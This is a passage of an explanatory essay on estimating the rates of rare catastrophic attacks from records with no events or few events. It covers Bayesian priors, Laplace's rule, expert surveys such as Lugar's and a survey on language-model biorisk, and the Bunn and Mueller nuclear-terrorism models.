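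The exaggeration gets worse if the analyst uses upper bounds for several factors. Suppose that the attempt rate, the chance of success and the harm per successful attack are independent and roughly lognormal, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the median of the product. The 95th percentile of the product is only 54 times its median, because all three factors are unlikely to be extreme at once. An analyst who meant to be cautious at the 95% level would therefore report a figure that the product has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding.

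Entering zero for the rate causes the opposite error. Expected deaths are then zero, so the calculation would show no added harm however much an AI system helped attackers, and no benefit from any safeguard. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, found how much a zero can change the result when they analysed the newborn's positive blood test. A false alarm rate of zero made it certain that the baby had the disorder, but raising the rate to one in 13,000 cut the chance to 4.9%.

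### When a bound is enough

A bound is enough when the decision would be the same for every rate below it. Suppose a kind of attack would kill about ten people and nobody has carried one out in 50 years. Expected deaths are then at most 0.6 a year, at 95% confidence. An official who would not pay for a costly safeguard to save 0.6 lives a year doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.5 or 0.0005.

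Upper bounds can also be used to reject claims, such as a release rate of one a decade, and to check the baseline of a risk model. Righetti's 0.15% a year is well below the bound, but a figure 30 times higher would also pass, so passing is only weak evidence that an estimate is right.

The rule also gives the length of record needed to support a given bound. Showing from the record alone that a rate is below one in 1,000 years takes 3,000 years without an event. Showing in the same way that the US aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is met would take three billion hours without a failure. A teaching note from the University of York calculates that if an event happens once in 100 trials on average, it takes 229 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Similarly, for an attack with a rate of one in 100 years, it would take about 230 years to have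 a 90% chance of seeing one.

These uses assume that the analyst chose the period without regard to the events in it. Suppose an agency restarts its count after every attack and announces that the danger is over once 30 years have passed without one. At a rate of one attack a decade, any given 30-year period has only a 5% chance of containing no attacks, but an agency that keeps watching will eventually see such a period, after about 190 years on average. For such cases, Chang recommends confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid no matter when the analyst stops.

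For the worst attacks, the upper bound alone is rarely enough to decide which safeguards are justified. If an attack would kill a million people, a rate of 0.06 a year means 60,000 expected deaths a year, which would justify very expensive safeguards. A rate of one attack per 100,000 years means ten expected deaths a year. Fifty years without an attack are compatible with both rates, so the official also needs a prior to judge which rates below the bound are plausible.

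## Choosing a prior when there are no events or only a few

The usual prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution. It has two settings, a and b, and gives each rate λ a probability density proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ)

A small a puts much of the probability near zero, a large b makes high rates unlikely, and the mean is a/b. Analysts like it because the arithmetic is easy. The chance of k events in T years is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λT). Multiplying the prior by this gives

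λ^(a + k − 1) × exp(−(b + T)λ)

which is another gamma distribution. A Gamma(a, b) prior and k events in T years therefore give a Gamma(a + k, b + T) posterior, whose mean is (a + k)/(b + T).

Since the analyst simply adds the events to a and the years to b, the prior acts like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b years. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, describes this as the common interpretation. Suppose the analyst starts with one imagined release in 20 imagined years. After 50 real years without a release, the mean falls from one in 20 years to one in 70. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, write the same result as a weighted average:

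posterior mean = b/(b + T) × prior mean + T/(b + T) × observed rate

In this example the prior gets a weight of 20/70 and the observed rate, which is zero, gets 50/70.

Averaging the Poisson formula over the posterior gives the forecast:

P(no events in the next t years) = ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + k)

### Default priors and an empty record

Many analysts prefer not to invent a record, so they use a noninformative prior, which is designed to add as little as possible to the data. Several exist for a Poisson rate, all with b = 0, and they differ only in a. The uniform prior treats every rate as equally plausible (a = 1). The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√λ (a = 0.5). Kerman proposes a "neutral" prior with a = 1/3. The scale-invariant prior is proportional to 1/λ (a = 0).

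None of these priors is a proper probability distribution, because the total probability over all rates from zero to infinity is infinite. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data usually gives a proper posterior. The table gives the posterior for the running example, with no releases in 50 years.

| Prior | Mean rate per year | Median | 95% limit | Chance of a release in the next ten years |
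|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.060 | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.038 | 9% |
| Neutral | 0.0067 | 0.0019 | 0.029 | 6% |
| Proportional to 1/λ | none | none | none | none |

The mean varies threefold across the first three rows, and the median sevenfold. A longer record with no events would not reduce these ratios because, as Kerman points out, the posterior's shape then depends only on the prior, and the exposure sets only its scale. The uniform prior gives a posterior mean twice that of the Jeffreys prior after 50 years without an event, and it would still do so after 5,000.

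The uniform prior gives the same limit as the rule of three, 0.060, because its posterior probability that the rate exceeds some value L is exp(−50L), which is also the chance of 50 years without an event if the rate is L. For yes-or-no trials, Tuyl and colleagues show that only two of the common noninformative priors agree with the rule of three: the uniform prior and one devised by the statistician Arnold Zellner.

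The case for the uniform prior rests mostly on intuition. Narsky traces the prior to Bayes and Laplace and notes that its modern defenders consider it the most natural choice. The main objection is that a prior can be uniform for a rate or for the average wait between events, but not for both. Two analysts who could both claim to have assumed nothing can therefore start with very different beliefs. One who spreads belief evenly over rates from zero to one release a year starts out 90% sure that the average wait is under ten years. Another who spreads belief evenly over average waits of 1 to 1,000 years starts out 99% sure that it is longer than ten years.

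Jeffreys looked for a rule that gives the same prior whichever quantity the analyst uses. His rule takes the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would separate one rate from its near neighbours. For a Poisson process with rate λ watched for T years, the Fisher information is T/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ.

The scale-invariant prior instead comes from requiring that the prior stay the same when the unit of time changes. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, derives it by assuming that the prior is some power of the rate, λ^d. Converting from years to decades multiplies every rate by ten, and the prior stays the same only if d = −1.

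Such a prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so the range from one in 100 to one in 1,000 years gets as much as the range from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and so on without end. Fifty years without a release barely distinguish among the low rates, so infinite weight remains near zero. A single event is enough to remove this problem. If there are no events, the analyst can set a lowest possible rate, but the answer then depends on that floor. A floor of one release in 10,000 years gives a posterior mean of 0.0042 a year, while a floor of one in a billion years gives 0.0012.

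A common workaround is a gamma prior with tiny values for both parameters, such as Gamma(0.01, 0.01). In the running example, this prior gives a mean of one release in 5,000 years, while Gamma(0.001, 0.001) gives one in 50,000 years. Choosing between two priors that both look harmless therefore changes the estimate tenfold.

### After one event

Counting Aum Shinrikyo's campaign, as the looser definition does, gives one event in 50 years.

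| Prior | Mean rate per year | Median | 95% limit | Chance of an event in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.095 | 31% |
| Jeffreys | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 24% |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.072 | 22% |
| Proportional to 1/λ | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.060 | 17% |

After one event, all four priors give an estimate. The mean under the uniform prior is a third higher than under the Jeffreys prior, compared with twice as high when there were no events. The medians under those two priors differ by about 40%, compared with threefold before. After k events the ratio of the two means is (k + 1)/(k + 0.5), so it is 1.2 after two events and 1.05 after ten.

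Kerman compares priors by the share of the posterior that lies above the observed rate, which is 0.02 a year with one event. That share is 74% under the uniform prior, 57% under Jeffreys, 37% under 1/λ and almost exactly half under his own, which is why he calls it neutral. This is a reasonable argument for the neutral prior when at least one event has occurred. As Kerman acknowledges, it doesn't apply to an empty record, because the observed rate is then zero and the whole posterior lies above it.

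### Laplace's rule of succession

Forecasters often reach for an older formula. If an event has happened in k of n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance in the next trial at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession follows from a uniform prior on the chance of success per trial. It amounts to adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record, so the estimate never reaches zero.

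Laplace's rule is straightforward to apply when the trials are separate and countable. Three of the campaigns in the earlier table of cases released a biological agent or toxin, and none aimed to start an epidemic. If those three were the full record, the rule would put the chance that the next such campaign aims at an epidemic at 1/5, or 20%. A Jeffreys prior would give 12.5%. Either figure could replace part of the earlier one-in-ten guess for getting from Aum to a contagious release, although that guess also covered the chance of releasing anything at all.

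Laplace's rule requires a number of trials, but time doesn't divide naturally into trials, and the result depends on the division chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and estimates a 2/3 chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The estimate in the running example also depends on this choice.

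| How the analyst cuts the 50 years | Chance of a release in the next 50 years | Chance of a release in 50 years before seeing any data |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 33% | 50% |
| Five decades | 45% | 83% |
| Fifty years | 49.5% | 98% |
| Days | 50% | 99.99% |

The last column explains the disagreement. A uniform prior on the chance per trial implies a 50% chance of an event in the first trial, however short the trial is. Someone who uses one-year trials therefore assumes, before looking at any history, that there is only a 2% chance of going 50 years without a release. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events to this 50% starting point.

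Sevilla and Erdil, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, replace the trials with a Poisson process. They begin with the prior proportional to 1/λ, which does not depend on the unit of time. Since this fails when nothing has happened, they add one imagined event. For S events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For an empty record, they reach the same formula by dividing time into ever finer trials, and again from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. In the running example, the formula gives a 17% chance of a release in the next ten years. This exactly matches the first row of the table for an empty record, because the time-invariant rule is the gamma-Poisson forecast with a uniform prior on the rate. The rule's forecast doesn't depend on how time is divided, but it keeps the uniform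 prior's lean towards high rates. They accept this, and warn that the imagined event makes low rates artificially unlikely and that the rule is a poor guide where there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

They also correct the bias in records that start with an event by leaving that event out of the count, which changes the exponent to −S. For example, 30 years have passed since the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway without another nerve-agent attack of that kind. Counting the 1995 attack gives a 44% chance of another in the next ten years, while leaving it out gives 25%.

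Here too, different priors give closer estimates when there is more data. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With only the last three such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gave 38% and Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gave 24%. With fourteen, going back to 1906, the 1/λ prior gave 44% and Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gave 40%.

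### Priors with a fixed mean

Analysts of nuclear power plants regularly need failure rates for equipment that has never failed, but they usually have some information from the history of similar equipment. One way they use it is through the constrained noninformative prior, which has its mean set from what is already known and is otherwise as spread out as possible, measured on the scale on which the Jeffreys prior is flat. For a Poisson rate, this is a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5/(prior mean), which is the Jeffreys prior with an exponential factor that gives high rates less weight.

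Suppose an analyst has reason to think that releases happen at about 0.11% a year, or one in 900 years. Then b = 450, and after 50 years without a release the posterior mean is 0.5/500, or 0.1% a year. The prior has a weight of 450/500 and the record only 50/500, so the record lowers the estimate by just a tenth. The 0.1% is therefore mostly the analyst's own assumption. It may still be right, but defending it requires support for the 0.11%, which might come from expert forecasts or from the record of other kinds of weapon.

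Priors with the same mean can differ in strength. The three priors below all have a mean of one release in 900 years.

| Prior | Prior median | Posterior mean, no releases | Posterior mean, one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05, b = 45 | 1 in 80 million years | 0.05% a year | 1.1% a year |
| a = 0.5, b = 450 | 1 in 2,000 years | 0.10% a year | 0.30% a year |
| a = 5, b = 4,500 | 1 in 960 years | 0.11% a year | 0.13% a year |

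With no events on record, the three posteriors are within a factor of about two of each other. A single release would separate them widely, because the estimate would then depend on a, the number of imagined events in the prior. One real event would greatly raise an estimate based on 0.05 imagined events but only slightly raise one based on five. The strength of the prior therefore matters most just after the first attack, when officials will be asking how much to revise their estimates.

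Winkler and colleagues made a similar comparison for their contrast agent, holding the prior mean at the old agent's 0.15% and varying the imagined number of patients from 1 to 5,000. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit varied substantially but never exceeded 0.4%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.8%.

Semkow, who works on radiation detectors that record no counts, also favours a more informative prior. Of the priors he compared, a maximum-entropy prior (the most spread-out distribution that satisfies stated constraints) had the smallest bias and the lowest average loss from error. He adds that noninformative priors are not valid if the analyst has any other information. An analyst of terrorism always has some, and at least knows that contagious releases are not seen every few months.

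### The dispute over zero events

Statisticians disagree about whether a default prior is acceptable when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues argue that it is not. For yes-or-no trials, they varied the prior across the symmetric range that statisticians usually consider noninformative, from nearly all the probability at 0 and 1 to an even spread. With no reactions among 167 patients given a contrast agent, the 95% limit on the risk ran from almost zero to 1.8%. With no reactions among ten patients, it ran from almost zero to 24%. They say the analysis cannot be called objective when default priors give such different results. All these priors are also absurd, because they give a 50% probability that the contrast agent harms more than half of the people who receive it. They propose fitting a prior to what one believes about the risk instead.

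Their opponents see a danger in such fitted priors. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, examine the case of zero events. According to Kerman, they have criticised priors in which *a* is below 1, especially those in which it is near zero, because examples show the prior affecting the posterior too much. Their paper on the rule of three favours the uniform prior among the noninformative candidates. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, extends the argument to trials with more than two outcomes, such as which of several weapons an attacker uses. He finds that a proposed all-purpose "objective" prior fails when some outcomes have never occurred, and sees no need to abandon the uniform prior.

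Winkler and colleagues fitted a prior for the contrast agent to a chosen mean and 95% limit. It has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, equivalent to 0.042 imagined reactions in 28 imagined patients. Although the prior seems to contain very little information, its median is roughly one reaction in 700 million patients. It therefore gives even odds that the new agent is almost perfectly safe, which few radiologists would believe given the old agent's record. After the 167 patients, the mean risk drops to 0.022%, a seventh of its starting value, and much of that drop comes from this unstated opinion about the agent's safety.

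Each side's criticism of the other's prior is correct. A uniform prior on the release rate gives ten times as much weight to rates between 0.1 and 1 a year as to rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and nobody who studies bioterrorism believes that. A fitted prior with a tiny a matches the quantities the analyst fitted it to but can give absurd values for others. For an attack with no precedent, an informative prior is the better choice, provided that the analyst first checks its mean, its median and the chance it gives of an empty record. The prior with a = 0.5 and b = 450 passes these checks fairly well. Its median is one release in 2,000 years, and it gives a 95% chance of 50 years without one.

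A gamma prior also cannot express the view that an attack may be practically impossible. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) credits Jeffreys with recognising, more than a century ago, that an analyst who has seen no events may need to put some prior probability on a rate of exactly zero. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that no group can release a contagious pathogen under present conditions, and otherwise expects one release in 20 years, using a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 20. Fifty years without a release are certain if the rate is zero and have a 20/70 chance under the gamma prior. After 50 such years, the odds that the rate is zero rise from 1:1 to 3.5:1, a probability of 78%, and the mean rate is one in 315 years, compared with one in 70 under the gamma prior alone. The part of the prior that covers nonzero rates has to be a proper distribution,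 so the analyst could not use the uniform or Jeffreys prior there without first setting a highest possible rate. Even so, a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend when the attackers are determined humans, and the evidence can usually support no more than "too low to matter".

### Using many priors at once

An analyst who cannot justify one prior can compute the answer under every prior that seems defensible and report the range. The crudest version uses a short list of priors. For the running example, the uniform, Jeffreys and constrained priors give mean rates of 2%, 1% and 0.1% a year.

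Zhao and colleagues developed a more systematic method for robots that inspect underwater structures and could fail catastrophically but never have. The analyst specifies only the probability that the rate falls in each of a few ranges. Infinitely many priors fit those probabilities, and the method finds the lowest and highest posterior means they could produce.

Suppose an analyst of releases gives a 30% probability to rates below one in 1,000 years, 60% to rates between that and one in 100 years, and 10% to rates between one in 100 and one in 10. After 50 years without a release, the posterior mean is highest, at 0.68% a year, if the first band's probability is all at one in 1,000, the second's at one in 100, and the third's at about one in 37. Placing the third band's probability at its top, one in 10, would give a lower mean, because 50 years without a release would be so unlikely at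 that rate that the band would hardly count afterwards. The mean is lowest, at 0.07%, if the first two bands' probabilities are at their bottom ends, zero and one in 1,000, and the third's is at one in 10. The analyst's beliefs and the 50-year record therefore support a mean release rate anywhere from about one in 1,370 years to one in 146.

The range is wide, but it includes only the analyst's actual uncertainty, and a reader can see which statement to challenge. Changing the boundaries or the percentages directly changes the range. If the same safeguard is worth buying at both ends of the range, the choice of prior does not affect the decision.

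More years without an event will not soon settle a disagreement about the prior. After T years with no events, the posterior mean is b/(b + T) times the prior mean, where b is the weight of the prior in years. Two analysts who use the same b therefore continue to differ by the same factor, however long the record grows. If one expects a release every 100 years, the other expects one every 10,000, and both use b = 450, then after 50 years without a release their estimates are 0.9% and 0.009% a year, still a hundredfold apart. A single release in those 50 years would have put their estimates at 1.1% and 0.21%, about fivefold apart.

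## Using expert forecasts as a prior and checking them against later years

An analyst who needs a prior for an attack that has never happened can ask people who study such attacks. They seldom answer in rates. More often they give a chance over a period, such as 20% within ten years. If attacks follow a Poisson process, the chance p of at least one attack in t years equals 1 − exp(−λt), and solving for the rate gives

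λ = −ln(1 − p)/t

A 20% chance of an attack in ten years is a rate of 0.022 attacks a year, or one in about 45 years. Dividing 20% by ten gives 0.020, which is close, but this shortcut gives too low a rate when the forecast is high. For a 90% chance in ten years, it gives 0.09 attacks a year, while the correct rate is 0.23.

Restating a forecast over a different period is also a good test of whether anyone believes it. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on weapons policy, discussed a claimed 20% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism, which compounds to nearly 90% over ten years and 99% over twenty. The blogger thought the yearly chance was about a tenth of the claimed figure.

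### The Lugar survey

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from a survey by Richard Lugar, a US senator who had co-written the law that pays for securing former Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questionnaires to 132 specialists whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). He left out serving officials, recruited from both the left and the right, and included several dozen people abroad. He wrote that he did not intend the survey as a scientific poll.

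The nuclear question covered any attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, whether by terrorists or a government. The biological and chemical questions covered a major terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities". The radiological question covered a terrorist "dirty bomb" affecting a major portion of a city. The last two columns of the table give the rates implied by the five-year means and the probability of 20 years without an attack at those rates.

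| Type of attack | Five years: mean (median) | Ten years: mean (median) | Rate per year | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | 0.036 | 49% |
| Biological | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | 0.044 | 42% |
| Chemical | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | 0.045 | 41% |
| Radiological | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | 0.063 | 28% |

Lugar added that the combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could find no combination of the means or medians that produces those figures. Compounding the four medians as if the risks were independent gives close results, 48% and 67%. Lugar warned against that calculation because the risks are not independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the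 combined chance is lower than this calculation gives.

The ten-year means are slightly lower than the five-year means imply at a constant rate. For radiological attacks, a 27.1% chance over five years would become 47% over ten, but the survey's ten-year mean was 39.8%. Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts underestimated the ten-year risk. But averaging can produce such a gap even if each expert assumes a constant rate. If one expert gives 10% for five years and another gives 50%, constant rates imply 19% and 75% for ten years, which average 47%, while compounding their five-year average of 30% gives 51%.

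### From 82 answers to a prior

To use a survey as a prior, the analyst converts each answer into a rate and fits a distribution to the rates. The Lugar survey gives enough detail to do this roughly for its five-year nuclear question. Of the 82 experts who answered, half gave a probability of 10% or less, 26 gave at least 20% and nine gave at least 50%. The median answer converts to a rate of 0.021 a year. About 32% of the experts are at or above 0.045 a year, and 11% are at or above 0.139.

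Two of these facts are enough to fit a two-parameter distribution, leaving the third to check it. A lognormal distribution that matches the median and the share above 0.139 has a standard deviation of 1.53 on the natural-log scale. It puts 31% of the probability above 0.045, almost exactly the observed share. A gamma distribution fitted in the same way has a = 0.44 and b = 8.3, and puts 34% above 0.045.

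The gamma prior shows how little the survey contributes. It is equivalent to observing 0.44 attacks in 8.3 years, which is close to the Jeffreys prior updated on eight years without an attack. Its mean is one nuclear attack in 19 years, and this falls to one in about 65 after 20 more years without an attack. The lognormal prior has a higher mean, one in 15 years, which falls to one in 58 after the same 20 years.

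This fit treats disagreement between experts as if it were uncertainty about the rate. If all 82 people had written 10%, the fitted prior would have been a single point, even if each of them was guessing. Booker and colleagues recommend asking every expert for a range as well as a best estimate. They also found that, across the four weapons and both periods, 12.3% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above, which suggests that many people wrote exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant that they had no idea. On the five-year question, an answer of 50% enters the prior as a rate of 0.139 a year, more than six times the median rate.

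### Mean or median

The way the analyst combines the experts' answers affects the estimated rate as much as the choice of distribution does. For the five-year nuclear question, the median answer implies one attack in 47 years and the mean answer implies one in 28. With the fitted distributions, averaging the experts' rates instead of their probabilities gives one attack in 15 to 19 years.

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of an attack in the next five years is the mean of their probabilities, and the expected number of attacks a year is the mean of their rates. So in principle the mean is the right average to use for expected harm, as it is when a single analyst is unsure of the rate.

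A few careless or extreme answers can dominate the mean forecast. On the ten-year nuclear question, four of 79 people answered 100%, and those four answers contribute five percentage points of the 29.2% mean. Because a probability of 100% converts to an infinite rate, the rates have no finite mean. Using the whole distribution and then updating it reduces the problem, because years without an attack count most against the highest rates. After 20 such years, the mean of the gamma posterior is below the experts' original median rate.

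### Twenty years later

Booker and colleagues found that none of the attacks in the survey had happened since 2005, and judged the experts' predictions poor. For any single weapon, though, the absence of attacks is only weak evidence against the forecast. At the experts' mean five-year forecasts, the chance of 20 years without an attack ranges from 28% for radiological weapons to 49% for nuclear ones.

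The combined forecast fits the record less well. A 50% chance in five years is a rate of 0.139 attacks a year. Over 20 years, that rate would produce 2.8 attacks on average, and the chance of none would be 0.5⁴, or 6%. Using the 70% ten-year forecast instead, the chance of none is 9%. If the analyst combines the four mean forecasts, the chance of 20 years without an attack is 2% if the risks are independent and 28% if they are as closely linked as they could be. The panel as a whole probably overestimated the danger, but the record is not enough to establish this firmly.

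A forecast can also be valid when no attack follows, since a 20% chance of an attack in five years leaves an 80% chance of none. Arms Control Wonk (2009) overlooked this when, after four years without a disaster, it suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. If the rate is constant, four years without an attack don't make one more likely in the fifth.

For illustration only, Booker and colleagues also used the survey as a prior, fitting a beta distribution to the answers. Updating this prior lowered the five-year nuclear estimate from 16.4% to 12.8% and the ten-year estimate from 29.2% to 23.2%. One five-year period without an attack would lower the five-year estimate by about that much. Four such periods, covering the 20 years, would lower it from 16.4% to about 8%.

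### Whether Iraq and Syria count

All these calculations assume that the count is zero, which is doubtful for chemical weapons. Lugar asked about a major terrorist attack with numerous fatalities but didn't say how many deaths that meant. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine, though the explosions probably caused most of the deaths. Islamic State's mustard gas attacks in Syria killed few people. The sarin attack on Ghouta killed far more, but if the Syrian army was responsible, it counts only under Lugar's summary, which describes an attack with weapons of mass destruction against a city or other target without mentioning terrorists.

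If the analyst counts one of these, the combined forecast looks much better. With 2.8 attacks expected, the chance of one or none is 24%, compared with 6% for none. If the analyst counts two, the chance of two or fewer is 48%. The chemical forecast alone implied 0.9 attacks in 20 years, so a single qualifying attack would be very close to the forecast. To score the survey fairly, an analyst would have had to set a threshold for what counts in 2005, such as ten deaths from the chemical itself.

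### Why quiet years cannot rank low forecasts

The record can count against a forecast of one attack in seven years but, as in the running example, it barely helps distinguish between the lowest rates. Suppose one expert estimates one attack in 100 years and another estimates one in 1,000. The chance of 20 years without an attack is 82% under the first estimate and 98% under the second, so 20 such years favour the second estimate by odds of only 1.2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without an attack. A single attack would favour the first estimate by about ten to one.

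Formal scoring of forecasts has the same difficulty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. In a quiet year the two experts score 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the attack happens, they score 0.980 and 0.998, which is nearly a tie even though the first expert gave it ten times the probability. The logarithmic score separates them better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so if the attack happens, the first expert scores 4.6 and the second 6.9. The first expert's score is 0.009 worse in every quiet year, and the two have equal average scores if an attack happens about once in 256 years.

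Scoring becomes practical when each forecaster answers many questions. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance per year, about five should happen within five years, and the chance that none do is under 1%. If the correct figure is 0.1%, the chance that none do is about 60%. Attack forecasts can rarely be scored this way, because there are few kinds of catastrophic attack and the same groups may be behind several of them.

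### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting. The survey asked how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might help someone use a biological weapon. It had fewer participants than the Lugar survey, but the institute calls it the largest study so far of expert views on this question. Participants estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's baseline is 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reach several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory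 troubleshooting.

The baseline forecast is equivalent to one such epidemic about every 330 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 50 years is 86%. The conditional forecast is equivalent to one every 66 years, but it can't be checked against past decades because AI systems did not then have the capabilities it is conditional on.

Neither number is an attempt rate, because "human-caused" as worded includes laboratory accidents and the threshold of 100,000 deaths excludes failed attempts. To convert 0.3% into attempts, an analyst would have to judge how much of the risk is deliberate and how often an attempt would kill that many people. If two-thirds of the risk were deliberate and one attempt in 100 reached the threshold, the figure would imply 0.2 attempts a year. If one in 1,000 did, it would imply two a year. The fivefold rise also combines any change in how often people try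 with any change in how often they succeed, so multiplying it by a separate uplift factor would count the same effect twice.

Both published figures are medians, which can be far below the mean when some experts give much higher estimates than the rest. If five experts give 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, nearly eight times as high.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, which tested how access to language models affected people's laboratory skill. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also expected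 that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, so they did not treat laboratory skill as the only obstacle.

The respondents' forecasts fell within a noticeably narrower range after they saw the trial result and each other's answers. An analyst should be careful about fitting a prior to that range, because the narrower spread would make the prior stronger even though people who have read one another's estimates are no longer giving independent opinions. With a mean of 0.3% a year, a gamma prior with a = 0.5 carries as much weight as 167 years of observation, while one with a = 5 carries as much as 1,667 years. The trial measured laboratory skill, not how often anyone attempts an attack, so it cannot justify the extra 1,500 years.

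### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

An expert can estimate each step that leads to an attack and multiply the estimates, instead of giving one overall number. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposes that two groups are capable of trying and that each makes a serious attempt to acquire a nuclear weapon or material in 30% of years. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. He puts the chance of acquiring either at 20%, averaged over theft, purchase and supply by a state. He then puts the chance of producing a working bomb at 40%, and of delivering and detonating it at 70%. By these estimates, an attempt ends in an explosion 5.6% of the time, so the risk is about 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

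Bunn offers these numbers as one plausible example. Halving the chances of acquiring the material and building the bomb cuts the ten-year risk to 8%. The attempt rate is just as uncertain. He counts three to six known attempts over the previous 15 years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and reaches 0.6 by allowing for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, his model gives a ten-year risk of 11% to 21%.

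The political scientist John Mueller uses the same kind of multiplication but reaches a very different answer. In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, he describes a long series of hurdles, from corrupting insiders without being betrayed to keeping a skilled team secret for months. Elsewhere he counts twenty such hurdles and notes that a group with a 50% chance of clearing each one would succeed about once in a million attempts. A Belfer Center reply to sceptics quotes his view that the likelihood of terrorists getting an atomic bomb seems "vanishingly small".

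At Bunn's attempt rate, one success in a million attempts would mean one attack in about 1.7 million years, while Bunn's own figures imply one in 29 years. Most of this gap comes from how many steps each estimate divides the task into and the chance it gives each step. With a 90% chance instead of even odds at each of twenty hurdles, the overall chance of success is 12%, higher than Bunn's 5.6%. Even odds at every hurdle are hard to defend, because a group that has cleared the first ten has shown that it is unusually capable, and its chance at the eleventh should be higher. Bunn's estimate divides the task too coarsely, since its single 40% chance of building a bomb covers many difficult tasks that readers have no way to check.

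Mueller and Bunn also disagree about motivation. Mueller cites evidence from a recovered al-Qaeda computer that the group set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on such weapons, while Aum Shinrikyo appears to have spent $30 million on making sarin. If al-Qaeda was barely trying, Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year is too high, however likely each attempt is to succeed.

The chance of no attack in the 20 years since Bunn's article was 50% under his example and almost 100% under Mueller's. The absence of an attack therefore shifts the odds towards Mueller by a factor of two. A reader who favoured Bunn's example ten to one at the start should now favour it five to one.

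Bunn's 29% matches the mean ten-year forecast in the Lugar survey, which he says is a coincidence. The match is also weak support for his estimate, because Lugar's question included attacks by governments, which Bunn's model excludes.

Years without an attack are even harder to interpret when the forecast was conditional. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, one of Lugar's respondents, wrote in 2004 that "on the current path" a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* names him and Lugar as the most notorious of those who predicted a mass-casualty attack. Writing for NDU Press (2018), Allison pointed out that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% a year raises the chance of 50 years without an attack from 0.5% to about 60%. If governments did reduce the risk after 2004, his forecast may have been right about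 what would have happened otherwise. But if that defence is always available, no record could count against him, so a conditional forecast is testable only if the forecaster says in advance what would count as leaving the current path.

### The case for asking experts anyway

Critics of the Lugar survey argue that people who worry most about weapons are the most likely to become weapons experts, and that high estimates make their expertise more valuable. Defenders reply that refusing to ask experts is worse, because an analyst still has to choose a prior and would then be relying on one unexamined opinion instead of 85. Booker writes that experts may be the only source of information about events nobody has seen.

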